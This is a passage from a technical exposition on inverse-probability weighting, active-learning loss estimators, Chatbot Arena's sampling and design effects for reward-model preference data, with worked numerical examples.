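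In the caution example, suppose the pool holds 9,000 everyday prompts and 1,000 medical ones, and the developer labels 500 of each at random. The inclusion probabilities are 1/18 and 1/2, so the weights are 18 and 2. Dividing both by their average of 10 gives 1.8 and 0.2, which is also what one gets by dividing each group's share of traffic by its share of the labels. The weighted share of choices for the cautious response is

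$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35,$$

and the coefficient returns to $-0.62$.

If the target differs from the pool, the developer multiplies each comparison's weight by how much more it counts in the target than in the pool. Counting medical comparisons ten times turns the weights of 18 and 2 into 18 and 20. The weighted share is then 56% and the coefficient $+0.25$, which match the figures for the stakes-weighted target with both lengths counted equally. The selection rule and the target enter the weight as separate factors, so a developer can revise the stakes later without buying new labels.

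The model with separate coefficients for everyday and medical prompts gains nothing from these weights, since its fit never depended on the mix.

### Prompt, response pair and rater

Selection often happens in stages. The developer picks a prompt, then two of the available responses, then somebody to judge them. The probability of the resulting label is the product

$$\alpha = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{pair} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{rater} \mid \text{prompt, pair}).$$

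Suppose each prompt has four responses, which form six possible pairs, and the panel has ten raters. A medical prompt is selected with probability 1/2, a given pair from it with probability 0.4, and a given specialist rater with probability 0.3. The product is 0.06, so the weight is about 17. For an everyday prompt, the corresponding probabilities are 1/18, 0.05 and 0.1, which give a weight of 3,600. If all pairs and all raters had equal chances, the weights would be 120 and 1,080, a ratio of 9. The unequal chances at the pair and rater stages raise the ratio to 216, which makes the estimate noisier.

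The probabilities of the later stages are conditional on the earlier stages, so the developer has to record them during selection. A rule that scores response pairs will give a pair quite different probabilities under different prompts. A stage with no choice contributes a factor of 1, so in ActiveUltraFeedback, for instance, only the choice of pair matters. If a randomised rule had picked one of the 435 pairs with probability $s$, that pair's weight relative to a uniform choice would be $1/(435s)$.

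The rater factor is the hardest to know. A developer who lets a vendor decide who answers the comparisons has no value for it.

### When the top score always wins

The proof fails for the standard loop because it requires positivity, the condition that every unit in the target has some chance of selection. A rule that labels the 1,000 highest-scoring comparisons gives those a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. Every labelled comparison then has a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing, and the unlabelled comparisons drop out of the sum in the proof.

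An inverse-probability weight requires a probability that somebody can compute. The outcome of an active learning run is hard to predict because it depends on earlier answers and on the network's random starting values, but once the model has scored the pool, a top-score rule selects pairs without any randomness. DRTS is a partial exception, because its random draws could have produced many different pairs. A developer could estimate a pair's probability by repeating the draw a few thousand times, although pairs that the draws almost never produce would still cause problems.

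One of two simple repairs that Farquhar and colleagues describe is to replace the maximum with a softmax, which picks comparison $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/T}$, where $u_i$ is its informativeness score. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores, and its effect depends on the scale of those scores. Entropy, for example, runs from 0 to 0.69, so at $T = 1$ the most uncertain comparison is only twice as likely to be picked as the most certain, which is close to random sampling. At $T = 0.1$ it is about 1,000 times as likely, and at $T = 0.05$ about a million times. Every comparison has a positive probability at all three temperatures, but at the lowest a developer would wait a very long time for some to be picked.

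The other repair reserves a share $\varepsilon$ of the selections for uniform random draws and makes the rest by the original rule. In a simple batch version with a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 1,000 labels, the developer labels the 900 top-scoring comparisons and draws 100 more at random from the remaining 9,100. The top 900 have an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1, while the others have an inclusion probability of 1/91 and a weight of 91. The weighted estimate is unbiased for the pool, but 90% of the labels cover only 9% of it, and the 100 random labels have to represent the other 91%.

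Mixing the two repairs seems more sensible. If the rule draws from the softmax most of the time and uniformly with probability $\varepsilon$, each comparison's inclusion probability is at least $\varepsilon$ times its value under uniform sampling, so its weight is at most $1/\varepsilon$ times its weight under uniform sampling. A uniform share of 10% caps that ratio at 10, however extreme the scores are.

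If some comparisons can never be chosen, weighting still removes the imbalance among the rest, but a bias remains. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimated loss falls short of the truth by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in Z} \ell_i,$$

where $Z$ is the set of comparisons with zero probability and $\ell_i$ their losses. (With a top-score rule, $Z$ changes from round to round, and a bias remains there too.) The size of the damage depends on the estimator. Take the caution pool again and suppose the rule can never pick a medical prompt. The cautious response would win 2,700 choices on the everyday prompts and 800 on the medical ones, or 35% of 10,000. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 27%, since it counts the missing prompts as zeros. The Hájek estimate is 30%, since in effect it assumes they resemble the everyday ones. The reward model fits the 30%, and no reweighting of everyday labels can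 reveal what raters think about medical prompts.

### Labels drawn one at a time

Inclusion probabilities are easy to state when the developer draws a whole sample at once. In an adaptive loop, a comparison's chance of ever being labelled depends on every answer that raters might have given along the way, so nobody can compute it. But the developer does know $s_t$, the probability with which the rule picked the comparison at step $t$ given everything before that step.

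Weighting the $t$-th label by $1/(N s_t)$ and averaging over the $n$ labels works when the same comparison can be drawn again, but not in active learning, where each comparison is labeled at most once and fewer remain at each step. For example, if a developer labels a pool of five comparisons in random order and every loss is 1, the selection probabilities are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimated loss is the average of these weights, 0.6, even though the developer has labeled the whole pool and its true mean loss is 1.

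The expected value shows what went wrong. At step $t$ the rule can pick only from the unlabelled comparisons $U_t$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell_t}{N s_t}\,\Big|\,\text{past}\right] = \sum_{i\in U_t} s_t(i)\,\frac{\ell_i}{N s_t(i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in U_t}\ell_i .$$

This is the pool's average loss without the contribution of the comparisons already labelled. Their losses are known, so Farquhar and colleagues add them back:

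$$a_t = \frac{\ell_t}{N s_t} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j<t}\ell_j .$$

Each $a_t$ is now an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, whatever happened in earlier steps. The average of all $n$ of them is the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. The loss from step $t$ appears once with the factor $1/(N s_t)$ and then again in each of the $n-t$ later terms with the factor $1/N$, so collecting terms gives

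$$\text{PURE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{N s_t} + \frac{n-t}{N}\right)\ell_t .$$

If the selection rule picks uniformly at random, every label should count the same, but PURE gives more weight to labels picked earlier. With two labels from a pool of five, the first gets a weight of 1.2 and the second 0.8. Labelling the entire pool doesn't make the weights equal either.

The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes this dependence on order. Since every $a_t$ is unbiased, so is any weighted average of them with constants $k_t$ fixed in advance, and the constants can be chosen to make each label's expected weight equal to 1. The weight on $\ell_t$ is

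$$v_t = \frac{k_t}{N s_t} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j>t}k_j .$$

There are $N-t+1$ comparisons left at step $t$, so the expected value of $1/(N s_t)$ is $(N-t+1)/N$. Setting the expected weight to 1 requires

$$k_t\,(N-t+1) + \sum_{j>t}k_j = N \quad\text{for every } t,$$

which can be solved backwards from the last step. The solution is $k_t = N(N-n)/[(N-t)(N-t+1)]$. The constants add up to $n$, and substituting them gives

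$$\text{LURE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t\,\ell_t, \qquad v_t = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-t}\left(\frac{1}{(N-t+1)\,s_t} - 1\right).$$

If the rule picks uniformly, the term in brackets is zero and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 once the whole pool has labels.

For a pool of five and two labels, the last condition is $4k_2 = 5$, so $k_2 = 1.25$. Then $5k_1 + 1.25 = 5$, so $k_1 = 0.75$. Suppose the rule picked the first comparison with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. The LURE weights are

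$$v_1 = \frac{0.75}{5\times 0.5} + \frac{1.25}{5} = 0.55, \qquad v_2 = \frac{1.25}{5 \times 0.1} = 2.5 .$$

If the reward model's losses on the two comparisons were 0.9 and 0.2, the estimates of the pool's average loss would be as follows:

| Weighting | Weight on the first label | Weight on the second label | Estimated pool loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| $1/(N s_t)$ only | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
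| PURE | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| LURE | 0.55 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Which of these estimates is closest to the truth can't be determined from a single run. PURE and LURE estimates average to the true value over many runs, and LURE usually varies less than PURE.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that both estimators converge on the true loss if every unlabelled comparison always has a probability of at least $\beta/N$ of being drawn, for some fixed $\beta > 0$. Making a share $\varepsilon$ of the draws uniformly at random guarantees this with $\beta = \varepsilon$. Their proofs also assume that the model's parameters are chosen without using the labels. The weighted loss is therefore a fair objective at any given parameter setting, but its value at the trained parameters is still too low an estimate of the true loss, as any training loss is. More accurate loss estimates also do not necessarily produce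 a better neural network.

The developer has to save the probability $s_t$ for each label at the time of the draw. Reconstructing it later would require the model and the exact pool from that step. A weekly batch fits the scheme if the developer draws its members one at a time using fixed scores and renormalises the probabilities after each draw. The scheme does not allow new prompts to join the pool midway, because the formulas assume a fixed $N$.

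### Chatbot Arena's sampling

Chatbot Arena probably has the best-documented preference dataset with adaptive sampling. The site selects which pairs of models people compare and fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices, though it uses the scores to rank models, not to train a reward model.

The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes a design close to the textbook one. At the time, the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength. The paper proposes an adaptive rule that picks each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate. If two pairs have equal estimated variance, the rule picks one with 400 votes about an eighth as often as one with 100. To make all pairs count equally despite uneven sampling, the paper weights each vote's loss by $1/P(A_t)$, where $P(A_t)$ is the probability of showing the pair $A_t$. A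 similar formula, using the probability at the time of each vote, gives an unbiased estimate of every pair's win rate. The theory requires each pair's probability to stay above some positive floor.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that, a year later, the site was no longer following the adaptive rule, and they recommended a return to it. They collected battles from January to March 2025 and calculated, for each provider, the largest share of a day's battles that any one of its models took part in. It was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site and had noticed that one of them rarely appeared.

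In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the paper's other claims but confirmed that its site showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes. Models in the overall top ten had a weight of 3, and other released models generally had a weight of 1. If the site drew both models in a pair in proportion to these weights, two new models would have been paired about 25 times as often as two models with a weight of 1.

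Unequal rates do not bias the scores if the site knows the rates and corrects for them by weighting. They do make the scores of popular models more precise and give those models' makers more data. It is less clear whether the public leaderboard was using such weights at the time. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) from Arena, formerly LMArena, records the adoption on July 23, 2025 of "an improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles inversely to their frequency. Confidence intervals widened as a result. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the open-source code that now computes the leaderboard, lists reweighting among the upgrades of the preceding months. The word "improved" suggests that there was an earlier scheme, but neither source describes one.

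Weighting by how often a pair appeared is not quite the same as weighting by its recorded probability, and the difference matters when prompts change. Imagine 10,000 votes in each of two months. In the first month, models A and B make up 10% of the battles and A wins 60% of their 1,000 meetings. In the second month, they make up 1%, and A wins only 40 of 100 because users have moved on to harder prompts. Weights based on the pair's overall frequency treat its 1,100 votes alike, and A's win rate comes out at 58%. Weights based on the recorded probabilities give

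$$\frac{600/0.10 + 40/0.01}{20{,}000} = 50\%,$$

which is the average over the two months.

Singh and colleagues found that the share of the site's prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and that 205 of the 243 public models had dropped to almost no battles, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model has no chance of being sampled for newer prompts, so positivity fails and recorded probabilities can't help. Singh and colleagues also simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through produced a completely different ranking from keeping all four models throughout.

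Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 2026, describes sampling as typically uniform, with boosts for new and leading models. It also claims that reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is true only if every pair keeps some chance of being shown, and it does not hold for models that have left the rotation while the prompts kept changing. Arena now publishes a list of those models, so outsiders can at least see where the problem might arise.

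The weights don't correct for who comes to the site or what they ask, because Arena doesn't control either. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into battles. These battles lean towards coding and towards longer and harder prompts. Their votes also favoured the response on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for these two biases. This correction relies on a model of the labels, so it works only as well as that model does. The new mix of prompts also changes the target, and neither added term corrects for that.

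### Estimated probabilities

Most existing preference datasets don't include selection probabilities. A developer can try to estimate them by training a classifier to predict, from features of each comparison, whether it received a label. The inverses of the predicted probabilities then serve as weights. These weights correct for selection if it was random once those features are taken into account and if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The developer can't confirm from the labelled data that the features were sufficient.

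Researchers can rarely check such weights against a known answer, but Pan and Pan (2026) could in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which studied whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. They gave GLM-5.3 a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems, then changed an intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's answer changed to the correct new one. Some researchers run tests like this only on problems that the model originally solved. Pan and Pan ran theirs on all 1,000, so they knew the results for both the selected problems and the full set.

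The model passed the test on 50.7% of all problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 it had originally solved, so selecting only solved problems inflated the pass rate by 7.4 percentage points. The correction applied the Hájek estimator to the solved problems, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated chance of being solved. This chance was estimated from the number of operations in the problem. It was 68% for problems with one operation and 26% for those with eleven, so the weights ranged from about 1.5 to 3.8.

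| Estimate | Pass rate | Excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 problems | 50.7% | – |
| Solved problems, unweighted | 58.1% | 7.4 points |
| Solved problems, weights from a logistic curve | 56.4% | 5.7 points |
| Solved problems, weights from a separate rate for each operation count | 55.5% | 4.8 points |

Weights from the logistic curve removed 23% of the gap, and weights from the more flexible version removed 34%. The remainder came from differences among problems with the same number of operations, which weights based only on the operation count can't correct. For example, on problems with eight operations, the model's pass rate was 50% for the ones it had solved but 41.5% overall. A classifier with more features might have removed more of the gap, and this was one model on one kind of task, so the percentages won't carry over to preference data. But a researcher who had seen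 only the solved problems could not have known that most of the bias remained.

Estimated probabilities can also hide a failure of positivity. Suppose an old project labelled 300 of the 1,000 medical comparisons in its pool, always taking those with predictions closest to 0.5, and kept no record of the scores. A classifier given only the topic will estimate a probability of 0.3 for every medical comparison. The resulting weights of 3.3 look moderate, but the true probabilities were 1 for the 300 near-ties and 0 for the other 700, so the weighted labels represent a pool of 1,000 near-ties.

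## The variance cost of weighting

Weighting removes the skew that a selection rule added, but it makes the estimate noisier. In the caution example, the developer bought 500 everyday labels and 500 medical ones. After weighting, the medical labels carry only a tenth of the total weight, so the estimate relies mostly on the 500 everyday labels. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of labels. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

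### Kish's approximation

In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a way to approximate the design effect from the weights alone. Suppose the labels $y_i$ are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights $w_i$ as fixed numbers. The weighted mean is $\sum w_i y_i / \sum w_i$, and its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}.$$

A simple random sample of $n$ labels would give $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the first by the second gives

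$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2} = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2(w),$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The second equality is easiest to see after scaling the weights to average 1. The design effect is then the average squared weight, which equals 1 plus the variance of the weights.

In the caution example, the scaled weights are 1.8 and 0.2, so the design effect is $(1.8^2 + 0.2^2)/2 = 1.64$, and 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 610. The railway poll used weights in the same ratio, so its 200 interviews have an effective sample size of about 122. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes how some pollsters account for this loss by calculating their margins of error from the effective sample size instead of the real one. For 1,000 labels with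 these weights, the conservative margin widens from 3.1 to 4.0 percentage points.

### Where the approximation misleads

The formula ignores the labels, and they affect the answer. Suppose the developer draws each label from either group with probability one half. In a large sample, the variance of the weighted share is the average of $w^2(y-0.35)^2$ divided by $n$, where $y$ is 1 if the cautious response won and 0.35 is the share being estimated. The average of $(y-0.35)^2$ is $0.21 + 0.05^2 = 0.2125$ for everyday prompts and $0.16 + 0.45^2 = 0.3625$ for medical ones. The variance is therefore

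$$\frac{0.5 \times 3.24 \times 0.2125 + 0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.3625}{n} = \frac{0.3515}{n}.$$

Simple random sampling gives a variance of $0.35 \times 0.65/n = 0.2275/n$, so the exact large-sample ratio is 1.55. Fixing the numbers at 500 each lowers it to 1.51. Kish's figure is a little too high because the large weights fall on labels that vary less than average, and it could be too low if they fell on labels that vary more. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) gives the general result that the variance is Kish's factor times the outcome variance, plus a remainder that depends on the outcomes. The reward coefficient $b$ has the same design effect as the share. With 1,000 labels, its standard error is 0.082, compared with 0.066 under simple random sampling.

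The formula is most reliable when weighting is unnecessary. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that its usual justification assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome, and in that case an unweighted estimate would do as well or better.

A reward model with several parameters has a design effect for each one. For example, a model might have separate caution coefficients for everyday and medical prompts. A simple random sample of 1,000 labels would contain about 900 everyday and 100 medical ones, but the developer has 500 of each. The design effect is therefore 1.8 for the everyday coefficient and 0.2 for the medical one, rather than 1.64 for both.

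The most dangerous failure comes from computing the formula on the sampled weights alone. Suppose a selection rule gives half the pool 99.9% of the draws and the other half 0.1%. The weights are about 0.5 and 500, and the true average squared weight is about 250. But 37% of samples of 1,000 contain nothing from the second half. The weights in such a sample are all equal, so the formula gives a design effect of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000. A developer can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here would be 0.5.

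### Many labels from one rater

Kish's formula also assumes uncorrelated labels, a condition listed in *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting survey samples. Preference data usually violate this condition because each rater labels many comparisons, and a rater who likes cautious answers will tend to pick them repeatedly.

Suppose $K$ raters each label $m$ comparisons, and any two labels from the same rater have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of all $n = Km$ labels is $n\sigma^2$ plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $Km(m-1)$ ordered pairs of labels that share a rater. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

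$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big],$$

so the bracket is the design effect from clustering. If 20 raters label 50 comparisons each and $\rho$ is only 0.05, it is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, and the 1,000 labels count as 290. Multiplying by the 1.64 from unequal weights, a standard approximation when the two are unrelated, brings this down to about 177.

Additional labels from the same people help less and less. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $K/\rho$, so labels from these 20 raters are equivalent to at most 400 independent labels. The limit is far lower on contested comparisons. In the gun-control example, where users split between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance between users is 0.16 out of a total of 0.25. This gives $\rho = 0.64$, so labels from 20 raters on that kind of question are equivalent to at most 31 independent labels. Because an entropy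 rule favours contested comparisons, it will also tend to raise the within-rater correlation.

Ignoring the clusters makes results look much more certain than they are. *Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2026) simulated surveys in which weights were related to outcomes and respondents were clustered. Nominal 95% confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the survey design contained the true effect only 10% to 44% of the time, compared with about 95% for intervals based on the full design. Weighting removed the bias, and most of the variance correction came from accounting for the clusters.

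When data are clustered, even weights that look sensible can reduce precision. *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) re-examines estimates of how American divorce laws affected divorce rates. Earlier researchers had weighted each state by its population to gain precision. For the first eight years after a change in the law, the standard errors were about half as large without those weights. People in a state share the same local influences, so a large population does not make the state's divorce rate a much better guide to the law's effect.

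The same arithmetic applies to raters. On the contested comparisons, the average of one rater's $m$ labels has variance $0.16 + 0.09/m$, which is 0.169 for 10 labels and 0.160 for 500. A rater with 500 labels therefore provides hardly more information about the population of raters than one with 10, but a fit that pools all the labels gives the rater with 500 labels 50 times the influence.

### When the bias is worth removing

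Whether weighting pays depends on the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. In the caution example the unweighted share is 0.55 and the target is 0.35, a bias of 0.20. The unweighted variance is $0.55 \times 0.45/n = 0.2475/n$. Weighting has the smaller error when

$$0.20^2 > \frac{0.3515 - 0.2475}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, when } n > \frac{0.104}{0.04} = 2.6.$$

Large-sample formulas are rough at three labels, but no realistic budget is small enough to make the unweighted fit the better one.

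Now suppose raters favour the cautious response on 35% of medical prompts instead of 80%. The target share is $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.305$, the unweighted share is 0.325, and the bias is 0.02. The unweighted variance is $0.325 \times 0.675/n = 0.2194/n$. The weighted variance is

$$\frac{1.62 \times (0.21 + 0.005^2) + 0.02 \times (0.2275 + 0.045^2)}{n} = \frac{0.3448}{n}.$$

Dividing the difference of 0.1254 by $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ gives a break-even point of about 314 labels. This is roughly a hundred times higher because the bias is a tenth as large and enters squared. If clustering multiplies both variances by 3.45, the break-even point rises to about 1,080 labels.

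A developer doesn't know the bias but can estimate it. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, start from the squared difference between the weighted and unweighted means. Part of that difference is noise, so they subtract the estimated variance of the difference and replace any negative result with zero. They then add the variance of the unweighted mean to estimate that mean's mean squared error, and compare it with the estimated error of the weighted mean. In their simulations, choosing the mean with the smaller estimated error did somewhat better than always weighting. The comparison assumes that the weights remove the bias, so it can't detect a selection effect that the weights miss.

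### Probabilities that reduce the variance

The 50/50 split was a poor choice for a developer who wanted the 90/10 target. Suppose group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the target and its labels have standard deviation $S_h$. With $n_h$ labels from each group, the variance of the weighted share is $\sum W_h^2 S_h^2/n_h$. One more label in group $h$ lowers this by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. At the best allocation the gain must be equal in every group, because otherwise moving a label between groups would help. Hence

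$$n_h \propto W_h S_h.$$

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1934. Here the products are $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.21} = 0.412$ for everyday prompts and $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.16} = 0.040$ for medical ones, so about 91% of the labels should be everyday. The variance is then $0.2047/n$, compared with $0.3434/n$ for a fixed 50/50 split. About 600 labels allocated this way would have given the same variance as the 1,000 the developer bought. Almost all of that gain comes from roughly matching the target, since a 90/10 split gives $0.2050/n$.

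The 50/50 split is nearly ideal for a different target. If each medical comparison counts ten times as much as an everyday one, medical prompts have 53% of the weight, and Neyman allocation puts 51% of the labels on everyday prompts. Developers who choose the target before buying labels can avoid most of the variance that weighting adds.

Weighting after the labels are collected can also reduce variance. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 comparisons at random from the whole pool and gets 880 everyday ones and 120 medical ones. Weighting them back to the known 90/10 mix removes the part of the error caused by the chance surplus of medical comparisons. Over many samples, this lowers the variance by about 10%, although Kish's formula would give a slight increase. Little and Vartivarian show that such gains arise whenever the groups used for weighting predict the outcome. If the groups predict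 only selection, weighting adds variance and removes no bias.

In principle, unequal probabilities can remove the sampling error. For example, suppose a fixed reward model has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on three comparisons, and the developer draws one comparison using those numbers as probabilities. Dividing the drawn comparison's loss by its probability always gives 1.0, which is the true total. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if every step of an active learning loop draws in proportion to loss, their corrected estimators equal the pool's average loss exactly, however few labels the developer has.

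Nobody can follow that rule, because the losses depend on labels that raters have not yet given. But a rule based on rough predictions of the losses gives part of the benefit. In Farquhar and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, where the selection rule favoured images with high expected loss, the corrected estimates varied about as much as the uncorrected ones or less. In their straight-line example, the rule selected unusual points without regard to loss, and the corrected estimates were unbiased but very noisy.

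Training needs different sampling probabilities because it requires estimating the gradient of the loss. For a reward model with a frozen representation and accurate predictions, a comparison contributes a gradient of typical size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\lVert x\rVert$, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The sampler should therefore draw a near-tie only 1.7 times as often as a pair with the same $\lVert x\rVert$ that splits 90/10. A softmax on entropy with a temperature of 0.1 would draw it 40 times as often. Informativeness rules may reasonably favor near-ties for training, but at such settings they favor them much too strongly.

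### Basu's elephants

Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, describes a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. Sambo was of average weight three years ago, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate can't be unbiased. They agree to choose the elephant at random, giving Sambo a 99 in 100 chance and each of the other 49 elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance. The draw picks Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

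Suppose every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, so the herd weighs 250 tonnes. The estimate is 5.05 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 24,500 tonnes with probability 0.01. Its expected value is exactly 250 tonnes, but neither possible estimate is close to that.

The mistake was to use probabilities that had nothing to do with the elephants' weights. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer (2007), in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*, recall Horvitz and Thompson's own condition for the best possible design, that the probabilities be proportional to the values. The owner could have set the probabilities from the list of old weights. If the elephants had all grown at the same rate, any draw would then have given the right total.

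A low-temperature softmax over informativeness scores creates the same problem. Most samples contain only high-scoring comparisons, so their weighted loss is too small. Occasionally a sample includes one low-scoring comparison, and its large weight dominates the loss. The weighted loss is correct on average over many samples, but the developer trains on only one.

### Limiting the largest weights

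A developer has four ways to limit this damage, and they differ in the bias they admit.

A floor on the selection probabilities adds no bias, provided the weights use the probabilities that include the floor. If a share $\varepsilon$ of independent draws is made uniformly at random, the scaled weights can't exceed $1/\varepsilon$. Since they average 1, Kish's design effect has the same upper bound. However, the floor leaves fewer labels for the comparisons the selection rule prioritizes. The table uses the earlier batch of 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, split between the top-scoring comparisons and random draws from the rest.

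| Random share of the budget | Weight of a random label | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 8.3 | 121 |
| 20% | 46 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 50% | 19 | 1.8 | 552 |

With a 10% share, the 900 top-scoring labels add almost nothing to an estimate of the pool's average, since 100 labels drawn at random from the whole pool would estimate it almost as precisely. A well-specified model may still learn a great deal from the top-scoring labels.

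Normalizing the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, would have fixed the statistician's estimate. With only one elephant sampled, the sampling weight cancels and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's measured weight. In the caution example with random group sizes, normalizing lowers the design effect from 1.67 to 1.55. It adds a bias of about $0.07/n$, which is negligible at 1,000 labels. Normalizing improves only estimates of an average, since the fitted reward is usually the same either way.

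Trimming caps the weights. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) treats the choice of weights as an optimisation problem and gives the example of keeping every weight between half and twice the uniform one. In the caution example, the closest weights within those limits that still average 1 are 1.5 and 0.5. They lower Kish's design effect to 1.25 but treat medical prompts as 25% of use instead of 10%. The table gives the bias and the typical error (root mean squared error) with 1,000 labels, in percentage points.

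| Weights | Bias, medical share 80% | Typical error | Bias, medical share 35% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Trimmed to 1.5 and 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Full, 1.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

Trimming beats full weighting up to about 11 labels when the groups disagree strongly, and up to about 1,400 when they nearly agree. A developer who uses a fixed cap should therefore loosen it as the dataset grows. Barratt and colleagues also offer a gentler version, which penalises uneven weights and lets the weighted sample miss its target slightly. If the target share is 50%, for example, it could accept any share between 45% and 55%.

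Smoothing replaces individual weights with their average among similar comparisons. Suppose half the everyday labels have a weight of 0.9 and half have 2.7 because of small fluctuations in the informativeness score. Giving all of them a weight of 1.8 lowers the overall design effect from 2.05 to 1.64. This introduces no bias if the fluctuations are unrelated to preferences. But suppose the cautious response wins 42% of the comparisons with weight 0.9 and 26% of those with weight 2.7. Its correct share of wins in everyday comparisons is 30%, but smoothing gives 34%. Smoothing is safe only within groups where selection no longer predicts the answer, which developers can check in the labels they have.

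### Testing whether the weights are needed

Econometricians have long debated whether to weight regressions, and much of their advice applies to a reward model with a frozen representation. DuMouchel and Duncan (1981), in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*, consider samples whose selection depends on the explanatory variables and not on the outcome. If the regression model is right, the unweighted fit is unbiased and has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimate, so weighting only adds noise. They cite a bound showing that if the largest weight is $R$ times the smallest, the weighted variance is at most $(1+R)^2/4R$ times the unweighted variance. This limit is 2.8 for the ratio of 9 in the caution example, and about 54 for the ratio of 216 that arose from choosing prompts, pairs and raters in turn.

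Their test checks whether the weighted and unweighted coefficients differ by more than chance. An easier, equivalent version multiplies every feature by the weight, adds the products to the regression as new features, and tests whether their coefficients are zero. The caution model has only a constant feature, so the new feature is the weight itself. In a logistic version with 1,000 labels, its coefficient is about $-1.40$ with a standard error of 0.09, so the model is clearly misspecified.

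The test is less helpful when the bias is small. If raters favour caution on 35% of medical prompts, the expected coefficient is $-0.14$ with a standard error of 0.085, and a test at the usual 5% level would find it significant in only about 39% of samples. But 1,000 labels is well past the break-even point of 314, so a developer who weights only after a significant result would usually keep the less accurate fit. Comparing estimated mean squared errors, as Little and Vartivarian do, is a more direct way to decide whether to weight.

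When the test gives a significant result, DuMouchel and Duncan recommend looking for a missing variable before turning to weights. In their analysis of how many years of schooling young Americans completed, the test led them to let the effect of local unemployment vary by race and the effect of a mother's education vary by sex. The corresponding step for the caution model is to add a separate medical coefficient.

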